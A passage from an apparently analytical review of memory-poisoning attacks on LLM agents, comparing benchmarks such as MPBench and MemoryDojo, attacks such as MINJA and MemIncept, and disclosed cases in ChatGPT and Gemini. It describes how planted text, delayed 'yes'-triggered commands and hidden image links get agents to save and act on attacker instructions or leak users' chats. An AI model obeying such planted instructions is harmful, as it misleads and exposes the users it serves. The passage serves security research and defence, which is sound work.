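None of these tests included honest records about the victim, so Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added some in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They attacked the medical agent with one pair of patient numbers and 50 wordings of the false link. In the main comparison, the memory store already held six honest records, two of them about the victim.

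| Store before the attack | Records retrieved | Behavioural success, GPT-4o-mini | Behavioural success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six honest records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six honest records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six honest records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The drop in the second row is large for so few records. This agent measured similarity by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. The doctor's question and the two honest records named only the victim, whereas the attacker's records named both patients, so the agent ranked them lower. Sending four attack queries instead of two did not help the attacker when the agent retrieved only three records.

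Attack success rose again when the agent retrieved more records. But six honest records and four malicious ones make ten, so an agent that retrieves ten may be reading its whole memory, which an agent in a hospital would not do.

Sunil and colleagues also tested a weaker attack than the original. They stopped shortening the questions while the stored ones still contained the false claim, which MINJA's last step is meant to remove. Their numbers are also rough. For example, 50 trials cannot produce a rate of exactly 52.94 per cent, so that figure must come from a different number of runs.

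They conclude that the attack would be very hard to carry out in a real hospital, where the store might hold millions of records. But only records that resemble the question compete with the attacker's, and there may be no legitimate records about a new patient. In their experiment, two relevant records did more to protect the MIMIC-III agent than 75 extra irrelevant records did in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

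A more refined attack also works in a large store. In *MemPoison* (2026), a single poisoned record among 1,000 to 7,000 honest ones ranked first in over 95 per cent of retrievals. The attack depends on a trigger, a particular wording in the later request, which is optimised so that the poisoned text lies apart from everything else in the store. MINJA did less well in the same tests and did much more harm to the agent's other answers. In a store of 8,000 honest records, accuracy on ordinary questions was 50 per cent after one MINJA record and below 20 per cent after four, compared with about 90 per cent under the newer attack. This contradicts Dong and colleagues, who found that MINJA had small side effects. The comparison is weak evidence against MINJA, because people promoting a rival attack have little reason to get the best out of it, but it does suggest that MINJA's records can be retrieved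 where the attacker does not want them.

Yang and colleagues tested crowded memories on a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, although the poison in their benchmark, MemoryDojo, arrives through a tool's output instead of a user's account. They first filled each of five memory systems with about 50 ordinary conversations (roughly 500 messages). The poison entered memory about as often as before, but all five systems retrieved it less often. The agent never acted on it with one system, Letta, but did what the attacker wanted in 1.5 to 5.3 per cent of later tasks with the other four. For the worst-affected system, 45 per cent of runs included at least one such task.

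### Who approves a record

Dong and colleagues describe agents that save a case only if the user was satisfied with it. The attacker is that user, so after leading the agent to the wrong product, the attacker only has to report that it was the right one. The open registry of AI agents on Ethereum has weak rules, but even it forbids owners to rate their own agents.

Only the shopping agent in the experiments works this way. The other two save every case, because their users cannot easily tell whether an answer is correct. Dong and colleagues call such feedback common practice and give Waymo, ChatGPT and Alexa as examples. Those services do collect ratings, but using ratings to improve a product is different from letting each user decide which records enter a memory that all users share.

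An operator could instead wait until a second user had confirmed a record before using it. An attacker with two accounts would get past this rule, and confirming many useful records would take a long time, but it would still be a better check than asking the record's author.

### Filters against MINJA

Dong and colleagues tried two ways of filtering out the attack. They first checked whether malicious records were separate from honest ones in the embedding space and found them thoroughly mixed, as one would expect from an attack designed to make its stored questions look normal.

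They then had GPT-4o read each query and flag suspicious ones. One version of its instructions described the trick used on the medical agent, and the other asked about any potential risk.

| | Attack queries flagged, specific instructions | Attack queries flagged, general instructions | Honest queries flagged, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
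| Medical, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific instructions caught almost all attack queries on the agent they were written for and none on other agents. The general ones blocked two-thirds of honest queries on MIMIC-III, which would make the agent useless. On eICU, however, they caught 90 per cent of attack queries and wrongly flagged only 6 per cent of honest ones, a better result than Dong and colleagues' assessment of such filters would suggest.

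The filter could work even better in practice than the counts of flagged queries indicate. Each shortened query relies on examples left by longer ones, so blocking the longer, more obvious queries might stop the sequence early. Testing this would require running the attack again with the filter switched on.

They dismiss other defences without testing them. They say that limiting each user's queries would fail if several attackers worked together, and that letting old records fade would fail if the attacker acted just before the victim did. Both objections are plausible, though coordination and timing make the attack harder. A query limit would do even less against *InjecMEM* (2026), which needs only one interaction. It combines a passage designed to be retrieved with a command trained to keep working when other text surrounds it.

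### Records that work as a set

A MINJA record contains a false link that a careful reader could spot. *MemIncept*, an attack presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, spreads its influence over several records instead. The attacker sends a set of requests that each look ordinary, and the resulting records bias the agent when it retrieves them together.

MemIncept finds its set of requests with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the set and keeps the versions that work best. One of the search's two passes looks for requests that together lead the agent to the outcome the attacker wants, and the other looks for requests close in meaning to what the victim will ask. According to its developers, MemIncept clearly outperforms attacks that rely on single records and succeeds about as often as openly malicious injections. They also report that neither automated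 filters nor human readers could easily flag it.

This resembles collusion among raters, who all give the same false verdict. Their effects add up, so an operator who removes half of the raters removes roughly half of the distortion. MemIncept's records contain different information and complement one another, like the earlier notes about a discontinued grinder and its approved replacement, so one may have very little effect without the other.

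That makes such an attack more fragile in one respect. If it needs three records and each is retrieved in 80 per cent of relevant sessions, independently of the others, all three are retrieved together in about half of those sessions ($0.8^3 = 0.512$). If it needs five, all five are retrieved in about a third. The real odds are probably better for the attacker, because records on the same subject tend to be retrieved together, but an agent that retrieves only three records cannot retrieve all five. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, found such a dependence in agents that store lessons from past tasks. Their attack succeeded much more often once nearly all of its lessons were in memory, and it weakened gradually as the agent accumulated other experience. The attacker also sent the final request, so the experiment tested joint effects but not harm to other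 users.

Removing a few records could therefore disable a whole set, if the operator knew which ones. The usual signs of collusion are of limited help in finding them. Operators can detect fake raters because they agree with one another too closely or share a source of funds, but the records in a cooperative set need not agree about anything, and one account can write them all over several weeks. The records must all be close to the same future question, so an operator could look for accounts that keep returning to one narrow subject. That search would also flag legitimate users, such as a café owner who often asks about her own deliveries.

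### Harm without an attacker

A sales manager preparing a bonus report might ask the coffee company's assistant to leave out orders below £100. If the assistant saves this as the way to add up sales, a colleague who later asks for last month's total will get a figure too low, with no sign that anything is missing. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination, in which the agent takes an instruction that was right for one user's purpose and applies it to another user.

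They wrote 34 such conventions for the medical agent's two databases and a simulated workspace on Slack, a messaging service for teams. Some conventions changed the meaning of a term, for example by treating "last year" as the past 12 months instead of the calendar year. Others changed how the agent processed data, for example by rounding costs, or which procedure it followed. The researchers paired each convention with up to three tasks from other users and ran each pair three times with GPT-4o. They compared the results with and without the first user's conversation in memory.

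They also tested a cleaning step. Before anything entered the shared store, a language model rewrote it to remove personal preferences and local rules, or saved nothing if it could not separate them from the rest. This table gives the share of runs in which the convention changed the second user's result, before and after cleaning:

| Type of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
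| Meaning of a term | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Data processing | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedure | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

The cleaning worked on Slack because the shared memory there contains only messages. The medical agent also stores the program code it wrote for each answer. The cleaner removed the sentence about rounding but left the rounding command in the code, and the agent reused that code when answering the next user. Procedures were the hardest to remove because they shape the whole program and no single line contains them.

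Users would have noticed few of these errors. On eICU, 98 per cent of the failures without cleaning were wrong answers and 2 per cent were missing answers. On MIMIC-III, whose databases are more complicated, the altered code often broke, and 41 per cent of failures produced no answer. A crash is better than a wrong answer here because the user at least knows to ask again.

The overall rates of 57 to 71 per cent come from tasks selected so that a misleading convention could cause an error. The researchers designed every convention to cause a checkable error, chose tasks related to it, and kept only tasks that the agent got right without it. The rates therefore don't estimate how often such errors happen at work, and nobody has measured how often such situations arise in an ordinary office.

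On MIMIC-III, a single innocent conversation changed 60 per cent of the selected results, while MINJA's 15 attack queries misdirected 57 per cent. The tasks and models differ, so the similarity of the figures means little, but an attacker evidently does not need elaborate tricks. Someone who wanted to distort the coffee company's sales figures could state an odd but defensible preference and wait. A filter for false statements would miss it, because the statement is true of the person who made it and the error arises only when the record no longer shows that it applies to that person alone.

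Stored notes can also leave out a user's uncertainty. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers questioned the agent in another. The notes sometimes stated the claim with more confidence than the user had, and editing them made the agents rely on the claim less. At the coffee company, "I think they may have stopped making that grinder" could be presented to the next salesperson as a fact.

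### Agents in team chats

The Slack setting comes from MURMUR, a 2025 framework by Patlan and colleagues for testing agents that serve a group. The agent keeps everyone's conversation history in its context instead of searching a separate memory, so the model's input for each request includes everything other users have said. Patlan and colleagues had used MURMUR to show that an attacker's messages can affect other members of the group over time.

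In the 2026 experiment, the agent made mistakes without any attacker, by repeating for one user a choice it had made for another. One user asked the agent to post meeting notes in the "general" channel. The agent said that channel was for official announcements and suggested "random" instead, and the user agreed. When another user later asked it to post a survey in the channel with the most members, the agent chose "random" again, so the survey reached half as many people as it would have in the largest channel. In a second case, the agent decided to leave out messages containing links when it counted one user's activity, and then did the same for a colleague who wanted a count of all messages.

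In both cases, the agent proposed the rule and a person agreed to it. An operator who searched the history for a suspicious user would find only people agreeing to a reasonable suggestion.

Team agents often hold passwords and access rights as well as facts. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents that use one person's account on behalf of another, and how this depends on whether the memory records who owns the credential.

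### How realistic is a shared store?

Dong and colleagues say that shared memories are common and cite ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone", which they say lets all users share their saved memories. They misread the setting, which controls whether OpenAI may use a person's content to train its models. It does not place one person's saved memories in another person's conversation, which MINJA would need, because the attack works only if the agent retrieves a specific record as an example.

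Most of their other examples, including the medical and shopping agents they attack, are research prototypes. Such a prototype may have a single memory only because its developers never had to serve users with conflicting interests, so even several prototypes are weak evidence about commercial products.

Sunil and colleagues give a better argument for shared memory. Doctors and nurses in one hospital ask about the same patients and the same databases, so a solution one of them finds is useful to the others. The same reasoning applies to a sales team, though commercial services support both separate and shared memories.

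Asking who can write to the store, as well as who reads from it, resolves much of this disagreement. In the hospital, everyone who can write to it is an employee with a login, and anyone who swapped two patients' records would risk dismissal and prosecution. MINJA is still possible there, but "any user" means one of a few hundred identifiable people. The experiments are more alarming for a store like the coffee company's, which strangers can write to and staff read from. None of the experiments measures how many deployed agents use a store of that kind.

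Dong and colleagues reply that separate memories would not stop an attacker who hijacks another user's account. They are right, but the attacker would have to break into each victim's account, and could then do worse things than plant a memory. Shared documents are a more serious way around separate memories. In simulations for *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), assistants with entirely private memories passed an attack to one another through the files their users exchanged. In larger groups, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants.

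A company can test whether its own assistant carries information from one user's conversations into another's. One employee logs in as a customer and mentions a harmless, unusual fact, such as a café whose doorbell plays a sea shanty. A few days later, a colleague asks the assistant about that café from a staff account.

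## Experiments on memory written from web pages, documents and tools

MINJA works only for someone who can chat with the agent. An outsider can instead put a false statement in a document the agent will read, such as a supplier's brochure that a salesperson asks it to summarise. The outsider never learns whether the agent has saved the statement and can only guess what the sales team will ask later. In experiments published in 2026, attacks by outsiders succeeded in from under 1 to about 70 per cent of cases, depending on the agent, the wording and what the researchers counted as success.

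### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

- **Explicit instruction.** Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as told. The text may come from the salesperson or from the brochure. A language model reads everything in its context as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell the two apart.
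- **Standing retention policy.** The developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a rule of this kind. If the brochure states as plain fact that a rival has discontinued its grinder, the agent may save this without anyone asking it to.
- **Compaction.** When a session ends or grows too long for the context, the agent condenses its history and saves the summary. The instructions for summarising rarely ask where a statement came from. An attacker can also make a document long enough to bring on compaction while the false claim is still in the context.
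- **Turning a finished task into a procedure.** After completing an unfamiliar task or recovering from an error, some agents write up the steps for reuse. If the brochure led the assistant to download prices from the supplier's website while preparing a quote, the download may become a step in every later quote.

A filter that looks for commands to save something can help only against explicit instructions. In the other three channels, the agent decides what to save, so the attacker only has to supply material that seems worth saving.

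### Six attacks on two agents

In June 2026, Dash and colleagues published MPBench, which has 3,240 test cases covering six attacks. They ran it on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research. Both agents used the language model GPT-OSS-120B and their default memory settings.

In each case, the agent performs an ordinary task with material, such as an email or a file, that contains the attacker's text. A second language model then checks whether the memory store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. Finally, a new session begins with a related request, and the researchers check whether the agent's answer or action follows the planted instruction.

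Two of the attacks don't follow directly from the channels. A conditional command tells the agent to save something when the user next says "yes" or "OK", which the user will probably soon say about something else. A false precedent is an invented record of a successful task that included a step the attacker wants the agent to repeat.

Dash and colleagues report the share of cases in which the agent saved the attacker's content and the share of those saves that changed its later behaviour. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases in which both steps of the attack succeeded.

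| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: saved × acted on = end to end | HERMES: saved × acted on = end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Instruction | 18.3% × 44.2% = 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% = 36.8% |
| Conditional command | Instruction | 67.9% × 13.8% = 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% = 70.5% |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45.1% × 11.3% = 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% = 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | Retention policy | 8.3% × 5.9% = 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% = 27.2% |
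| False precedent | Retention policy | 31.7% × 11.7% = 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% = 26.0% |
| Planted step | Procedure | Not possible | 58.3% × 61.7% = 36.0% |

How often an attack gets into memory is, on its own, a poor guide to how dangerous it is. OpenClaw saved conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones but, once they were saved, acted on them less than a third as often, so the two attacks succeeded about equally often overall. On HERMES, repeated claims got into memory most often, but conditional commands did more harm.

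The rates are for later requests designed to match the planted content, not for everything a user might ask. A language model wrote the test cases. For email, team chat and web pages, the researchers gave the agent the text in a labelled block and told it to treat the contents as untrusted. A real agent would have to open the page itself, which it might never do, but it might also get no such warning.

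### Why HERMES was easier to poison

Across the five attacks that work on both agents, the average end-to-end rate is about 5 per cent on OpenClaw and 44 per cent on HERMES. Both agents ran on the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it.

Dash and colleagues point to three design choices in HERMES. It has a more permissive retention policy. It starts compaction at 2,200 characters, about a page of text, which an attacker can easily supply. It also copies its saved memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only if the agent decides to run a search.

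How the agents read memory probably contributes more to the gap than how they write it. On average, HERMES saved the attacker's content about twice as often as OpenClaw did, but it acted on what it had saved nearly four times as often. This is only a rough guide, because Dash and colleagues did not change one design choice at a time. They could test the explanation by making HERMES search its memory as OpenClaw does and rerunning the same cases.

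An agent does not always follow the poison in its context. HERMES loaded its saved facts automatically, yet it acted on fewer than half of the false ones.

A cautious agent also forgets useful things. The features that make HERMES easy to poison are meant to help it improve over long projects, and MPBench does not measure how much usefulness OpenClaw loses by being cautious. The benchmark also includes only one later session per case, so it may understate the danger of planted procedures. HERMES revises its procedures as it uses them and treats any step that caused no error as sound, so a planted step could become more firmly established with each use.

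### One poisoned tool result, many later tasks

Yang and colleagues tracked poison over longer periods in MemoryDojo, which contains 155 trajectories. In each trajectory, an agent performs a series of tasks in separate sessions but keeps the same memory throughout. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from a single area (office work, travel, banking or team chat). Another 31 mix the four areas, and the remaining 31 put a long history of ordinary conversations before the mixed tasks.

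The researchers poison the result of a single tool call, normally in the first task. The attacker's goals, such as transferring $10 to a certain account or recommending a particular hotel, are harmless stand-ins for real damage. A trajectory counts as affected if the agent pursues the goal in at least one later task.

They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, first with plain poison and then with an optimised version. A second model produced the optimised version by repeatedly rewriting the text, using a description of the memory system and the results of practice tasks. In this table, each arrow goes from the result with plain poison to the result with optimised poison. The figures cover the 93 trajectories that stay within one area.

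| Memory system | What it stores | Later tasks in which the poison came back | Share of those in which the agent acted on it | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 90% → 93% | 23% → 47% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full sessions | 86% → 93% | 24% → 32% | 38.7% → 66.7% |
| Graphiti | A network of facts | 33% → 31% | 23% → 30% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | Core notes plus searchable archives | 65% → 72% | 24% → 64% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
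| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57% → 72% | 14% → 29% | 14.5% → 39.8% |

Graphiti's results show that counting poisoned entries in a store does not measure how often searches return them. Some form of the poison entered Graphiti's store in 98 per cent of runs, about as often as it entered A-MEM's, but searches returned it far less often. Graphiti keeps the full text of each session, but its search returns only short statements of how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the store contained the poison word for word, but the search results did not include it.

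Optimisation helped the attack mainly by making the agent more likely to follow the poison once it was retrieved. With Letta, the agent retrieved the poison only slightly more often, but followed it in 64 per cent of the tasks where it did, up from 24 per cent. Optimisation also made the attack more noticeable, because the share of tasks the agent completed correctly with Letta fell from 69 to 54 per cent.

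With plain poison, the Letta agent pursued the attacker's goal in 15.3 per cent of all later tasks, and 16.7 per cent of trajectories were affected. Because the two figures are so close, the attack probably worked in most of the later tasks when it worked at all, though long trajectories count for more in the first figure. Letta adds its core notes to the context every time, as HERMES does with its saved memory, so an instruction that gets into those notes can affect one task after another.

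The experiment compares whole products, which differ in how much they retrieve as well as in what they store. A-MEM retrieved the poisoned content more often than Mem0, even though it returns only five results and Mem0 returns up to 20, so the number of results cannot fully explain the difference.

The results also depend on the model. Yang and colleagues reused the poison optimised for Luna on three other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta brought the poison back in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15 per cent of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, 85 per cent of Memora's trajectories were affected, more than with Luna. Graphiti had the smallest share of affected tasks with each of the four models. These results support some general conclusions about memory design, but one model's success rate may not hold for another. MPBench used only one model, so its success rates may not hold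 for others either.

### Copies of the poison

MemoryDojo compares the store before and after the poisoned session to separate persistence, in which the original entry keeps coming back, from propagation, in which it gives rise to new ones. When poison comes back later, the researchers check whether it came from the original entries, newer ones or both. Depending on the memory system, newer entries were involved in 18 to 40 per cent of these cases with plain poison and 37 to 63 per cent with optimised poison. However, newer entries rarely came back without the original.

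These copies appeared even though MemoryDojo removes retrieved memories from the session record before the memory system processes it. An agent that saved its whole context, including retrieved memories, would probably produce more copies.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the original and its copies may reinforce each other, because the agent finds several entries that agree. The copies could also be a result of obedience, since an agent that obeys the poison more often leaves more records of doing so. In either case, an operator who finds a poisoned entry has to look for whatever the agent wrote after reading it. Nobody deleted the original in these runs, so the figures don't show how well early deletion would work. Removing it quickly would have prevented many of the copies.

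### Starting with a full memory

Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. In the last 31 trajectories, which are the tests described earlier, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The fair comparison is with the same mixed tasks run without those conversations. Arrows here go from the result with an empty memory to the result with a filled one.

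| Memory system | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Memora | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |

The two columns measure different things. A mixed trajectory has about 21 tasks after the poisoned one, so with Memora an average of just over one of them went wrong. These errors occurred in 45 per cent of the trajectories, with about two and a half in each one affected. Checking a random task would therefore seldom reveal an error, even though someone who used the assistant for a month would have a good chance of being harmed at least once.

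Letta went from the highest share of affected tasks to none. Yang and colleagues think the earlier conversations may have influenced what Letta promoted to its core notes. A ranking of memory systems tested with empty stores may therefore be wrong for systems that people have used for a while.

The researchers also inserted the optimised poison halfway through the single-area trajectories. The share of later tasks affected fell from 46 to 7 per cent with Letta but rose from 21 to 25 per cent with Mem0, so earlier memories don't protect every system.

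### False memories about a user

The poison in MPBench and MemoryDojo mostly concerns how to carry out tasks. In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues instead tried to make personal assistants remember something false about their users, such as a preference for a certain brand or a wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain address. An assistant has good reason to remember its user's preferences, so a false one does not look out of place.

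They combined documents from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and program code, with 700 false memories. 500 of the memories were about preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 were about actions the assistant should take. They looked for wording that would work for many documents and memories by repeatedly having one language model propose a template and another explain why it had failed.

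GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 per cent of the false preferences and beliefs when it controlled its own memory. An older attack, which hides the false memory in an invented user review, achieved only 4.2 per cent in the same test. The low figure is weak evidence of the model's safety, since a better template raised it almost to the maximum.

The rate also fell when the assistant did not write its own memories. In some products, a separate model, the memory manager, reads the conversation and selects what to keep. GPT-5.5's rate was then 75 per cent for preferences and beliefs, and for actions it fell from 91.5 to 46.5 per cent. The attacker has to get past both models, because the assistant must include the false claim in its reply and the manager must then save it.

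Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the six models. It saved 64.2 per cent of the false preferences and beliefs, but only 6.5 per cent of the memories about actions. It often told the user about the suspicious text. When GPT-5.5 did not save a false memory, it almost always answered the question without mentioning the attack in the document. Part of the difference comes from the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 saved false memories less often when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it setups modelled on those of Claude and Gemini, which present documents and memory tools differently.

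### From a saved memory to a harmful action

Pulipaka and colleagues tested what happens after a false memory is saved. They put false memories into the stores directly, so that they could compare models that had rarely saved any with the rest. With the false memory in context, the six models did what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of agent tasks related to it and 6 to 17 per cent of unrelated tasks. *Hidden in Memory* calls the first range a retrieval rate in its introduction, but its results show that the range measures actions after retrieval.

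They also calculated how often a fixed version of the attack worked from start to finish for five of the models. These are the results for related agent tasks, with a language model choosing which memories to retrieve:

| Model | Saved, of all attempts | Retrieved, of those saved | Acted on, of those retrieved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90% | 86% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 99% | 83% | 65% |
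| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 97% | 95% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 98% | 82% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |

Claude's last two percentages before the total are based on only three saved memories. In the larger test, it acted on 60 per cent of the false memories it was shown. It was protected because it rarely saved them, so it would be much less protected if another model wrote its memory.

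The method of retrieval mattered most when requests were unrelated to the false memory. A language model that chose memories by relevance retrieved only 13 to 18 per cent of the false memories about actions. An embedding search that returned the five nearest of 40 to 60 memories included the false one at least 98 per cent of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the way requests to an agent generally resemble memories about what an agent should do. Such a search also always returns five memories, even if nothing in the store is useful.

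They also tried some of their attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did in 22. This confirms that the attack works on real products, but the rates are not comparable with the earlier ones because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

### Multiplying success rates correctly

The general formula for an attack with three stages is

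$$P(\text{success}) = P(W)\;P(R\mid W)\;P(B\mid W,R),$$

where $W$ means that the agent saved the content, $R$ that the content came back later and $B$ that the agent acted on it. Each rate after the first has to be a share of the cases that survived the stage before.

The two rates mentioned earlier for *InjecMEM*, 76.6 per cent after retrieval and 35.6 per cent jointly, differ because the planted text was retrieved for only 46.5 per cent of later questions on its subject ($0.465\times0.766=0.356$). On a second memory system, MemGPT, the joint rate was 18.1 per cent.

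Even the joint rate of retrieval and obedience depends on when the researchers stop counting. The agent retrieved the planted text for 61 per cent of the first questions on its subject but only 35 per cent of the first 50, as other conversations filled the memory. If the agent still obeyed the text 76.6 per cent of the times it retrieved it, the joint rate would be about 47 per cent for the first questions and 27 per cent for the first 50.

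These rates also apply to a well-equipped attacker. *InjecMEM* uses the model's internal weights to optimise its command, and the researchers sent the text directly to the agent. They also described a version in which a compromised tool delivers the text, but did not measure how often it succeeds. A command optimised for one 7-billion-parameter model failed completely on the 3- and 14-billion versions from the same family. Optimising the command on two sizes at once raised its conditional success on the largest to 64 per cent.

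MemoryDojo's retrieval rate is a share of all later tasks, including those in runs where the poison never entered memory, so it already accounts for failed writes. For Mem0 with plain poison, the correct calculation is $0.567\times0.139$, or 7.9 per cent of later tasks. Multiplying this by the write rate of 61 per cent would count the failed writes twice and understate the attack, giving 4.8 per cent.

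The stages can also interfere with one another. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined four attacks on four memory systems. Rewording the poison to make it easier to find in searches reduced average write success from 59.4 to 47.3 per cent. Retrieval success fell from 93.1 to 77.9 per cent when the memory system rewrote the text before storing it. Multiplying the two higher figures, each measured in isolation, suggests that 55 per cent of the poison would get through both stages, while multiplying the two lower figures gives 37 per cent.

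Finally, a rate for one later session can greatly understate the risk from an entry that stays in memory for months. OpenClaw saved 68 per cent of conditional commands and acted on a saved one in 14 per cent of follow-up sessions. If ten relevant sessions followed and each were an independent chance, the agent would act on the command at least once in

$$0.68\times\big(1-0.86^{10}\big)\approx 0.53$$

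of cases, compared with 9 per cent for a single session. The true figure is probably lower, because an entry that the agent ignores once is likely to be ignored again. MemoryDojo's results show the same contrast, with few tasks but many trajectories affected.

### Language models as judges

These researchers used language models to decide whether an agent had saved the poison and, in many cases, whether it had acted on it. Dash and colleagues checked a random sample of the verdicts by hand and found that the verdicts agreed with human judgment, but do not say how closely. In MemoryDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna was both the main agent and the judge.

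Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, found commercial models too unreliable for judging whether an agent had behaved safely, so they wrote fixed rules for each of their 1,896 cases. A rule might check, for example, whether the agent had sent a bank balance to the attacker's address. People who independently reviewed 100 cases agreed with 97 per cent of the verdicts.

A judge's errors matter most when the measured rate is low. If a judge wrongly saw the attacker's influence in 6 per cent of harmless answers, that error alone could account for OpenClaw's 5.9 per cent rate of acting on saved false facts. The same error would hardly change the results for conditional commands on HERMES. The end-to-end rate of 0.5 per cent is therefore best read as "very rare" rather than as an exact figure.

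The two benchmarks also rank attacks differently. In MPBench, false facts were less successful than commands on both OpenClaw and HERMES. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* compared false information with instructions that lie dormant until a later request, and found false information to be the greater risk overall. The benchmarks use different agents, wording and scoring, so defenders cannot yet assume that one kind of attack deserves less attention.

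### If the memory belongs to a team

MPBench excludes stores shared by several users, and MemoryDojo and *Hidden in Memory* follow one user at a time, so how their results would carry over to a team's memory can only be inferred. However, Dong and colleagues showed that an entry from one user's session can mislead an agent serving another, which is the basic step in poisoning a shared memory.

A team would probably give an outsider more chances to get something saved. If ten salespeople each asked the coffee company's assistant about the same brochure, and each session had OpenClaw's 8.3 per cent chance of saving a false fact, at least one session would save it about 58 per cent of the time, and one save would be enough to expose all ten salespeople. This assumes the sessions are independent. The figure would be lower if the same model made the same decision each time.

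The most effective kind of poison might also change when a team shares the agent's memory. A false memory that one salesperson prefers a certain brand may never affect the advice a colleague gets, so the rates in *Hidden in Memory* could overstate the danger to a team. A false statement about a supplier or a planted step in the quoting procedure would apply to everyone. False facts were the least effective poison on OpenClaw, partly because the agent rarely saved them. A team's larger number of sessions would partly offset this by giving the agent more chances to save them.

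Colleagues would also add honest entries, which could crowd out the poisoned ones as ordinary conversations did in MemoryDojo. This could happen mainly on subjects that many people write about.

A colleague would find mistakes harder to recognise than the salesperson who opened the brochure, because the salesperson might remember where a claim came from, while the colleague would see only the team's own notes. The colleague might also have more authority. For example, a note saved while a trainee was reading a document could later influence how the assistant prepares a payment for the finance manager.

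Researchers could test much of this by changing MPBench slightly so that two accounts use the same memory, one opens the poisoned document, and the other sends the follow-up request.

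## Memory attacks seen in deployed assistants

There is much less evidence about memory attacks on assistants in everyday use than on agents in laboratories. Most of it comes from demonstrations in which a security researcher poisons the memory of an assistant they control and then tells the vendor. A demonstration proves that an attack worked on a real product at the time, but not that anyone else has tried it. A few reports describe attempts by people who hoped to profit.

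### False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report because it considered this a model safety issue, not a security concern. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a more alarming version of the attack that he reported a month later.

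A user looks at an untrusted web page or document with ChatGPT's Mac app. Hidden text in it makes ChatGPT save an instruction to memory, telling it to include an invisible image in its replies. The image's address points to the attacker's server and contains what the user has typed, so loading the image sends that text to the attacker. ChatGPT applies the saved instruction in every new conversation, so a single page can leak all of the user's later chats.

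OpenAI had known since April 2023 that image addresses could leak data. That December it added a check for unsafe addresses, but only in the web version. The Mac app later launched with the same weakness, which OpenAI fixed in September 2024. Rehberger stressed that the fix stopped only the leak, and that web pages could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

To defend against such writes, Google's Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, including memory, while processing untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around this by delaying the write. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions. These made Gemini add a conditional command to its summary and then offer to tell him more. When he said yes, Gemini treated the command as his own request and saved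 that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. It later gave the false age when he asked how old he was. The conditional commands in Dash and colleagues' benchmark use the same trick.

Rehberger reported this in December 2024, and Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. The low likelihood rating has some basis, since the victim has to open the attacker's document and continue the conversation, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory. The impact depends on what the attacker stores. A false allergy would matter more than a false age. According to the news site Techzine, Google had stopped earlier data leaks by restricting the links that Gemini could display, but took no further steps against prompt injection or delayed commands.

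### A poisoned summary on Amazon Bedrock

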